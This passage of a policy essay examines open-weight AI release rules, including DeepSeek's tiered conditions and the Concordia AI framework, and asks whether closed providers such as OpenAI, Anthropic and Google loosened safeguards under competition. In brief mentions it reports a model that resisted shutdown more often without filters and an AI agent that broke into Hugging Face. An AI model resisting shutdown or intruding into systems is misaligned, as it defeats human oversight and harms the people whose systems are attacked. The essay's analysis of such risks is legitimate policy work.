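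### How far image abuse is a guide to cyber and biological misuse

Partial controls are worth having against image abuse. If 1,000 people would each use a model to make fake nude pictures of a different person, and controls stop 950 of them, there are 50 victims instead of 1,000.

The same controls may do much less when one success is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose the 1,000 people are trying to make a dangerous pathogen and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. Without controls, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If controls stop 950 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 39%. If each person's chance is one in a million, the controls cut the overall risk from about 0.1% to 0.005%, which is again a 95% reduction. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who get past the controls are likely to be more skilled than those who don't.

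Biological misuse has obstacles that image abuse lacks. Producing abusive images with a model takes only a computer, but making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders, whichever model the customer used.

Cyberattacks are somewhere in between. Most do limited damage, so stopping some of them helps, but a single attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. Defenders can also fix their software, which makes an old model less useful for attacks over time. By contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could make a fake nude picture as easily in 2024 as in 2022, and dangerous biological knowledge may stay useful for just as long.

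Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. It is weak evidence at best, because the open-weight models that most worry biologists and security experts are very new. Governments have had years to learn from image abuse, count the sites and change the law when it failed, but with a pathogen, an outbreak might be the first clear sign that the controls had failed.

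## DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

Controls that others apply after a release leave gaps, so the developer's decision about whether to publish the weights matters a lot. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on how it will make that decision. By the next day the document was no longer on its website.

### Separate approval for weights

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews reports that each now needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek considers safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to publish. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek plans to test the model in four areas:

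- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer steer, modify or shut down the model.

The journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that in each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people as less worrying if it shows no tendency to deceive them. This is reasonable for a hosted service but less reassuring when the weights are released, because a user can fine-tune a well-behaved model to behave badly.

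DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Check the model against fixed red lines, add safeguards (preferably ones that survive release), consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee |
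| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still be L3 for cyberattacks. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

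The ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists their teams, which include safety and legal but also product and operations. Outside experts attend only when DeepSeek invites them. But DeepSeek promises to keep the staff who test models independent of the staff who release them.

Outsiders would find it hard to check the committee's decisions. Each model card is supposed to list the risks DeepSeek tested for, summarise the results and explain why DeepSeek published the model. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

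### The missing document

The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed on 4 December that the policy was gone. Its article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) relies on copies that readers had saved. Some developers had taken the policy as a sign that DeepSeek would stop releasing weights, although it opens with a commitment to open weights. DeepSeek does not seem to have explained the removal. That weekend, ChinaTechNews described the policy as if it were still in force.

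DeepSeek has withdrawn an announcement before. In August it took down the release notice for its V4-Pro-0813 model within 24 hours but kept the model listed in its API documentation, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版突遭撤回*. The model was real, and DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI to assess it. The policy may likewise return with corrections. Until then, it is good evidence of how DeepSeek thinks about releases, but nobody can hold the company to it.

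### A worked example

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. These numbers are invented, and DeepSeek would not rely on a single score, but they illustrate how the tiers move.

| What happens | Strongest open-weight model at the time | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek proposes a model that scores 63 | 60 | L2 |
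| DeepSeek releases it, then proposes a 62 | 63 | L1 |
| A rival releases a 75, then DeepSeek proposes a 74 | 75 | L1 |

The model at 62 would have been L2 before the model at 63 came out, and the model at 74 would have been L2 the day before the rival's release, though neither became less capable in the meantime.

The L3 boundary also moves, because it depends on the best closed model. A model that scores 82 is L3 while the best closed model scores 80, but it drops to L2 if a closed developer releases one that scores 90. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so DeepSeek will probably not reach L3 often. When it does, it may only have to wait for a better closed model before releasing the weights.

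The bar for L2 has already risen in a similar way. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker at cyber tasks than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so a new model with V4-Pro's cyber ability would have counted as L1 in that area. Z.ai raised the bar again in August by releasing the much stronger GLM-5.3.

### When existing models are a fair baseline

The case for releasing the 74 model is quite strong. Nobody can recall the rival's 75 model, so a criminal who can't get the 74 will download the 75 instead. Withholding the 74 would deny honest users a second supplier and make almost nobody safer. OpenAI used the same marginal-risk reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

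This reasoning works only if the two models are close substitutes. A model that scores 62 and runs on a laptop could help many more attackers than one that scores 63 but needs a server with eight chips, yet the first would be L1. Price also matters, because a criminal can afford many more failed attempts with a cheap model such as V4-Pro. DeepSeek specialises in cheap models, so it should compare what attackers can do with each model on a given budget, as well as what each model can do at its best.

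DeepSeek's L1 test sensibly compares a model only with others that people can already download. A closed model is a poor baseline for a release because its provider can monitor and ban users. Tse and colleagues, in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, would also count abilities that are cheaply available from closed models, and they recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier. But a model well below that frontier can still be the most dangerous one that anybody can run without monitoring.

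CNAS (2026), an American think tank, prefers to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. An attacker using a model that is six months out of date can still harm a hospital.

### How small steps add up

Suppose DeepSeek and a rival take turns releasing models, each scoring two points higher than the last. After ten releases, the strongest open-weight model has gone from 60 to 80. If each release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.2 percentage points, the ten together raise it by 2 percentage points. A committee that considered only the latest increase would approve each release, even if it would have refused a single release that went from 60 to 80.

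Each company can also cite the other's last release to justify its own. Similarly, some closed developers' policies let them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without it.

DeepSeek seems to have noticed the problem. According to 程, its staff must estimate how much risk a release adds beyond that of existing models, and how much it adds to the total risk over time. They must also record how severe and how likely the harm is, and how uncertain they are. Estimating the total risk will help only if a high estimate can stop a release.

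The red lines could stop such a climb, because they do not change when a rival releases a model. DeepSeek takes its five red lines, which cover the four risk areas, from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each accounts for what the model makes possible, who might use it and where people will run it. If the red line for hacking corresponded to a score of 78, the climb in the example would end at 76.

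DeepSeek requires the red-line check only for L2 and L3. If a less careful company publishes a model that scores 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 84 is then L1, though it is well past the red line at 78. DeepSeek could still hold it back under its general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk, but the L1 tier would not prompt the check. DeepSeek's model would add little danger once the other was out, but if the line stops mattering as soon as one company crosses it, every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. Running the check on L1 models too would at least force DeepSeek to decide openly, within the company, that the line no longer applied.

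### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November sorts releases by how much risk remains, using three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. The risk must be broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals or fine-tunes it to do harm.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits or staggers access, for example by lending the model to vetted researchers or offering it through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
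- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong here after its release, only hosts, defenders and others outside the company can still reduce the harm.

Tse and colleagues set the boundaries by weighing a model's abilities, its likely users and the settings in which they will run it against society's ability to withstand the harm. So a model could be too dangerous to publish in January but acceptable in December because hospitals have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Those fixes are a much better reason to relax a limit than a rival's release, because they reduce the damage the model can do, whereas the release only makes it harder to say who was responsible.

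The framework also recommends stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with thousands of people who could not have done it themselves. The framework therefore treats testing after malicious fine-tuning as necessary before release. DeepSeek's test, as the press describes it, is weaker because it runs without server-side filters but leaves in place the trained refusals, which an attacker would remove.

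Z.ai cites its release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security companies tried the model first, then other users got access through the API, and the weights came last. A developer can cancel the release at any point before the weights are out. But the stages are useful only if the developer is willing to cancel, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were still easy to bypass.

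Unlike DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks. They see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk greater than offering the model as a closed service, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But the red lines they adopt cover loss of control, so a developer following the framework would still have to consider it.

Their view has some support. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on closed models inside OpenAI, and the most capable models are closed. But Concordia AI's own assessment of V4-Pro-0813, published on 25 November, is some evidence against it, because the model resisted shutdown much more often without the provider's filters. That one test does not settle the question, but it makes DeepSeek's choice look safer, particularly because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's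 server.

### Removing cyber skills before release

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open releases safer. The Chinese commerce ministry's proposed ban on exporting offensive cyber AI gives them another reason to limit this ability.

How much this achieves depends on whether the companies add refusals or remove the skill itself. Users can easily undo refusals, but removing the skill could make the models worse at ordinary programming and less useful to defenders.

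The companies could make their claims much more convincing by letting an outside group fine-tune the weakened model on attack code and publish how quickly the skill comes back.

### What happens to people who already have a copy

People who have downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using them, but they may not be able to download the next model. ChinaTechNews expects that DeepSeek's most capable models could be available to users abroad only through its API. A company that moved from Claude to DeepSeek to avoid depending on a provider would then have to choose between keeping an older model and depending on a new provider in China.

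The copy also gives a customer less bargaining power as the closed model gets further ahead. If nobody released a better open-weight model for a year, the lag between open and closed models would grow from about three months to about 15. Anthropic would then have little reason to worry if a customer who needs to find flaws in software threatened to switch.

### Whether the supply is closing

The main developers have lately been sending mixed signals.

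| Developer | Signs of closing | Signs of staying open |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Kept its top Qwen3.6 model and Qwen4-Max behind its API | Published Qwen3.8-Max in August and a smaller Qwen4 model in December |
| DeepSeek | Wrote conditions for releasing its most capable models | Restated its commitment to open weights and uses the MIT licence |
| Meta | Withheld the weights of its Muse Spark models | Cannot take back the Llama models that people already have |
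| Moonshot | Wants a share of the revenue that hosts earn from its models | Published Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November |
| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety work | Published them after two weeks |

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson sees a general trend towards closed models and stricter licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6, for example, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which keep prices down even for patients who buy brand-name drugs. Without open-weight models, a few companies could charge far more for the same work.

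Licences that claim a share of hosts' revenue probably affect customers more than the naming rule does. They raise the cost of hosting, and therefore the cost of leaving a closed provider. They might also encourage developers to keep releasing weights, because developers would earn money when other companies host their models.

Business interests may affect decisions to release weights more than safety policies do. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Alibaba probably kept its top Qwen3.6 model closed for business reasons. Alibaba has a huge cloud business, so it can serve users itself and sell them other things. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips, and releasing weights brings them attention, investment and staff without requiring them to serve every user.

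This could change as the start-ups grow. In August, DeepSeek was reportedly trying to raise nearly $8 billion at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion (钛媒体, *DeepSeek重启融资，三年市值对齐腾讯？*). Investors who pay that much will eventually want profits, and a company with more money can buy more chips and serve more customers itself. For now, DeepSeek still seems short of computing power, which 钛媒体's *DeepSeek涨价，“价格屠夫”梁文锋“收刀”* suggests as a possible reason it raised its API prices that month. Nobody has shown that open releases are profitable in the long run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) called the commercial strategies behind them uncertain and warned that the Chinese government's support might not last.

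### What Beijing might do

*Red Lines* counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models, but the Chinese government could stop all seven at once.

Beijing has so far let open-weight releases continue. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised in July that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be released with open weights. Moonshot published K3's weights a day early.

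At a conference that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Open models bring China prestige and cloud customers, and pressure expensive American rivals. Webster expects officials to step in only if they see a security risk that outweighs these benefits and that they can't reduce another way.

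Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to make Chinese officials ban open-weight releases. Running a top model takes expensive hardware, and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A cyberattack on China, or a demonstration that a model can help make a dangerous pathogen, seems more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they could require developers to filter training data instead.

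On 17 August Webster asked whether Beijing would accept the open release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Eleven days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of turning software flaws into attacks. The release is the best evidence that Beijing tolerates more risk than many expected. But the export ban the commerce ministry proposed in October suggests that this tolerance has limits, at least for cyber abilities.

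If Beijing does act, foreign users may get little warning. Chinese developers are several months behind American ones, so officials can wait for something to go wrong in the United States and then block the next Chinese release. Webster thinks a major incident could lead them to block only the most advanced releases. A clinic in Jakarta would probably still get new models for translating leaflets, but the defenders and programmers who most need an alternative to the best closed models would have to keep using the last one they downloaded.

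## Whether closed providers have loosened their safeguards

DeepSeek planned to judge its releases partly by what rivals had already published. American companies have written similar comparisons into their safety rules, which is one reason to worry that open-weight models will weaken the safeguards on closed ones. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have lowered protection for the general public because of open weights. They have given approved security specialists more freedom, but they have also become stricter with their newest models. Google's rules would make it hard for outsiders to tell if it had relaxed its safeguards.

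### How open weights could loosen a closed model

The pressure could reach a closed provider in three ways:

- Customers leave over refusals. In July 2026 a developer claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs, for $250, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) points out that this is one user's account and not a benchmark result.
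- Developers argue that a safeguard is pointless once a rival model lacks it. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of attack, a closed provider that refuses the same request annoys honest customers and stops few criminals.
- Politicians argue that limits only handicap domestic firms. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in July that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

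The argument that open-weight models make a safeguard pointless applies only to what those models can already do. GLM-5.3 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, which gave OpenAI a reason to relax the filters on GPT-5.5 but not those on a much stronger model. However, a security analyst may still leave the stronger model for a weaker one just because the weaker one answers requests that the stronger one refuses.

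### Fewer refusals without less protection

A provider can reduce refusals by correcting needless ones, allowing vetted users to do more, or weakening safeguards for everyone. Outsiders can easily confuse these changes.

Suppose a provider receives a million security requests a month, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the honest ones. The table, which uses invented numbers, compares ways to halve the number of honest requests the filter blocks.

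| Filter | Malicious requests blocked, out of 1,000 | Honest requests blocked, out of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | About 50,000 |
| Better at telling the two apart | 950 | About 25,000 |
| Same filter, set to block less | 800 | About 25,000 |
| Same filter, with half the honest requests exempt after vetting | 931, if attackers send 20 requests through vetted accounts | About 25,000 |

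Honest customers as a group would see the same improvement in all three cases, but attackers would gain most if the provider simply set the filter to block less. A provider that announces fewer false alarms would therefore also have to publish the share of malicious requests it still blocks before others could judge the change.

### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it then requires. The most direct passage about rivals is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI rates a model's ability as "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. If another frontier developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI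 can adjust its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's does little when the rival's model is open-weight, because a self-hosted copy keeps so few protections that almost any safeguard on a closed model exceeds them. The main remaining restraint is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

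The framework could also allow OpenAI to loosen safeguards in a less noticeable way. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly does not clearly apply to this judgement.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August because its models were approaching the Critical threshold. The clause about rivals may be changed or removed.

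Anthropic has already changed its rules with competitors in mind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) explains that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

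Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of competition weakening a written safety commitment, though Anthropic made the change before the competition it feared had appeared. Its reasoning covers careless developers in general, whether or not they publish weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The company still promises to maintain or strengthen its existing filters against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

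In the new policy, Anthropic also makes promises that depend on competitors, all of which require more caution. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their safety.

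Open-weight models could stop both promises from taking effect. Anthropic could not claim a clear lead if an open-weight developer were only a few months behind. If that developer published its model's weights, the developer would struggle to show that the risk was contained, because anyone could remove the model's refusals. Anthropic would no longer be bound to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises don't cover.

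Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company the most room to loosen its safeguards. When Google decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. Google gives the example that if similarly capable models have few protections, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Open-weight models fit that description very well. The passage does not require Google to disclose when it uses this reasoning, or to stay safer than the other models. Google leaves the comparison out of its test for models that could greatly speed up AI research, so the comparison would not justify weak safeguards there.

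### Whether anyone has used these clauses

OpenAI has probably not used its clause, because it does not seem to have made the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. Google could use its version within an ordinary release decision, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro are evidence that Google's safeguards were weak, but not that Google had weakened them.

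When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, OpenAI had a good opportunity to loosen its safeguards. It could plausibly have argued that a rival had released a model with High cyber ability without comparable protection. OpenAI's definition of High includes automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. GLM-5.3 could do some of this, and its safeguards were easy to bypass. Four days after the release, however, OpenAI announced stricter safeguards for its next model.

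### Cyber refusals and vetted access

The clearest loosening came in June, before Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that OpenAI made its specialist security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests. The US government's order had just taken Mythos 5 away from its users, which gave OpenAI a chance to win them over. GLM-5.2 came out the same month and may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, though it was a poor substitute for Mythos 5 on the hardest work.

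Anthropic first tightened its safeguards, adding a filter to satisfy the government and get Fable 5 back on sale. The filter also blocked more harmless requests. By 20 July, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was adjusting the rate of false alarms to make its models more useful to researchers, which sounds like a correction of needless refusals. Because the adjustment started from the stricter filter, Fable 5 could have refused less in August than in July but still more than when it first came out.

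In August OpenAI gave more defenders access to its strongest cyber models through Daybreak, a programme that lets security firms and researchers use advanced models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does much the same. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Security* news page listed two posts, "Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands" and "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows". A third post, on 3 September, introduced Daybreak for "Frontline Defenders".

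The "window" is presumably the time before attackers have comparable models. Open-weight releases are one obvious reason it could narrow, as are theft and the misuse of closed models. If open weights did prompt OpenAI to expand Daybreak, the company responded by giving defenders better tools while keeping the filters for everyone else.

However, vetted access predates the open-weight models of 2026. Anthropic's policy has allowed different safeguards for trusted users since October 2024, and OpenAI's framework listed trust-based access as a safeguard in April 2025. Competition from the 2026 models may still have sped up the expansion of vetted access.

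Vetting also makes commercial sense because it lets a provider remove refusals that would inconvenience a security firm more than it will tolerate, while keeping the filter for everyone else. Hugging Face may be an example, as OpenAI gave it trusted access after it had switched to GLM-5.2. But OpenAI's own models had just broken into Hugging Face, so embarrassment explains the offer at least as well as fear of losing a customer. A clinic's security contractor has no such claim on OpenAI's attention, and one who fails the vetting or never hears of it still has to put up with the refusals or use open weights.

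### Astra's stricter safeguards

OpenAI became much stricter with Astra, the model it was preparing to release in September and the first it rated Critical for cyber ability. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. For other users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop a task.

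OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user might have to review an action the monitoring flagged. Through the API, the task would stop, so an agent reorganising a company's accounts overnight could leave the job half finished. OpenAI also admitted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

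This is strong evidence that OpenAI was willing to annoy paying customers for the sake of safety, even when GLM-5.3 had just become available. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI behaves when an open-weight model is an equally good substitute, because no open-weight model was close to Astra, and customers who needed Astra's abilities could not get them by leaving. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.5 would be a better test of whether competition from open-weight models pushes it to loosen safeguards, because GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5.

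### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Both companies also slowed some of their development. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many projects related to Astra and cyber research also stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI said it did this because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

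Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. So when the company acted, within a month of the release of Kimi K3's weights, it was at least partly following its own rule. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". But he was explaining why OpenAI had tightened its standards, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the pressure claim.

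In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. 刘 reports that in November OpenAI described safety measures for every stage from training to release, and confirmed that it had paused training internal models to meet its standards.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve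 later ones. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards.

The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead, and about a third of a four-month lag, which is closer to most recent estimates for open-weight models. Anthropic may recover some of the time later in development, but it plans to extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

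In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as first moves towards a law that would bind the whole industry. An industry leader could gain from such a law, and outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic had planned for November. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have caused the rise.

One purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft. Stolen weights, like published ones, would run without Anthropic's filters or monitoring, so better security preserves a closed model's safeguards even if Anthropic doesn't change what the model refuses to do.

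The pauses don't rule out the possibility that closed providers have loosened refusals. Anthropic, for example, could delay its next model and still relax the filter on Fable 5. But the pauses do count against the broader fear that open-weight competition leaves closed developers no time for safety, since these developers had time and used some of it for that purpose.

### Pressure from rivals and from Washington

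The table lists what each company changed and the most likely source of pressure. Several of these attributions are uncertain because a company can have more than one reason for a change.

| Change in 2026 | Who got more or less | Most likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| June: GPT-5.5-Cyber becomes more permissive | More for people using the security model | A closed rival, Mythos 5 |
| July: Fable 5 returns with a new filter | Less for everyone | The US government |
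| July: Anthropic works on false alarms | More for honest users, if the filter still stops attackers | Complaints from researchers, some of whom could switch to open weights |
| August: OpenAI expands Daybreak | More for vetted defenders | Attackers catching up, partly through open weights |
| September: OpenAI restricts Astra | Less for the public | Astra's own abilities and the Hugging Face breach |
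| November: Anthropic delays training | Nobody immediately | Anthropic's own safety concerns |

Sacks wanted fewer limits on American models, but the US government's orders in June led Anthropic to add one. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put sanctions on Chinese AI companies "on the table". If the government can restrict Chinese models, it can help American companies compete without loosening limits on American ones.

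Closed providers may have drawn the same conclusion. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026) also accused closed providers of stepping up such lobbying. One unnamed source and one outspoken supporter of open models are weak evidence. But a provider that fears losing customers can lobby against open-weight models or cut its price, and either might cost it less than an accident caused by weaker safeguards.

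Competition can also improve safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns of a commercial race to the bottom, but Amodei thinks companies also compete to be more responsible. In the November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He gives no figures and has an obvious stake in the story, but this kind of competition could plausibly help closed developers resist pressure to loosen their safeguards.

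The argument that safeguards are pointless also gets weaker if open-weight developers add their own. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the reduction lasts, a security analyst who is tired of Claude's refusals will gain less by switching to K3.1 Pro. But people can still download GLM-5.3 instead.

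### What would show that open weights were the cause

The best evidence would come from an outside group sending the same set of malicious and honest requests to the same closed models every month. The group would compare responses in a subject where open-weight models had just caught up with responses in one where they had not. For example, if a new open-weight model matched GPT-5.5 in cyber ability but not in biology, the group would compare the closed models' responses to cyber and biology requests.

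| Malicious requests that GPT-5.5 blocks | Before the open release | Three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| Biology | 95% | 93% | −2 points |

The extra eight-point fall in cyber would suggest that the open release mattered, but it would not prove it, because a closed rival might have released a more permissive security model in the same months, as OpenAI did in June. The case would be much stronger if the same pattern followed several open-weight releases and appeared at more than one provider. It would also help if the provider tightened its filters again after new open-weight models stopped appearing.

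The number of honest requests blocked matters just as much. If GPT-5.5 blocked fewer of them while still stopping 95% of the malicious ones, open-weight models might have led OpenAI to build a better filter, which would benefit almost everyone.

Internal records could settle the question faster. Under its framework, OpenAI must document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its sales staff presumably know why large customers leave. Direct evidence would include a memo in which staff argued that a filter was no longer worth its drawbacks because GLM-5.3 would do the work it blocked.

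Outsiders can't see such memos, but evaluators who work inside the companies might. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and Amodei wants the law to require this of other developers. Those evaluators would need to examine everyday decisions about refusals as well as tests of the newest models, because a provider is most likely to relax its safeguards on an older model that open-weight models have already matched.

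## Three public statements of July 2026

A closed provider that is losing customers to open-weight models can change its own product or hope that the government restricts its rivals. In July 2026, US officials were considering such restrictions, and the AI industry published three statements relevant to them. A large group of companies defended open weights in a letter dated 24 July. Anthropic, which had declined to sign it, published its own position on 27 July. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down.

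### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July, the model came close to the best American ones on many tests and cost much less. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to keep American companies away from Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered four ways of doing this:

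- Put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.
- Publish a security warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models.
- Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Use the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

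Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, and officials who worried more about national security had become more vocal. Uren thought the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

A ban would have deprived American customers of most of the leverage they get from open weights, because the American open-weight alternatives were much weaker. David Sacks accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

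### What Washington has done since

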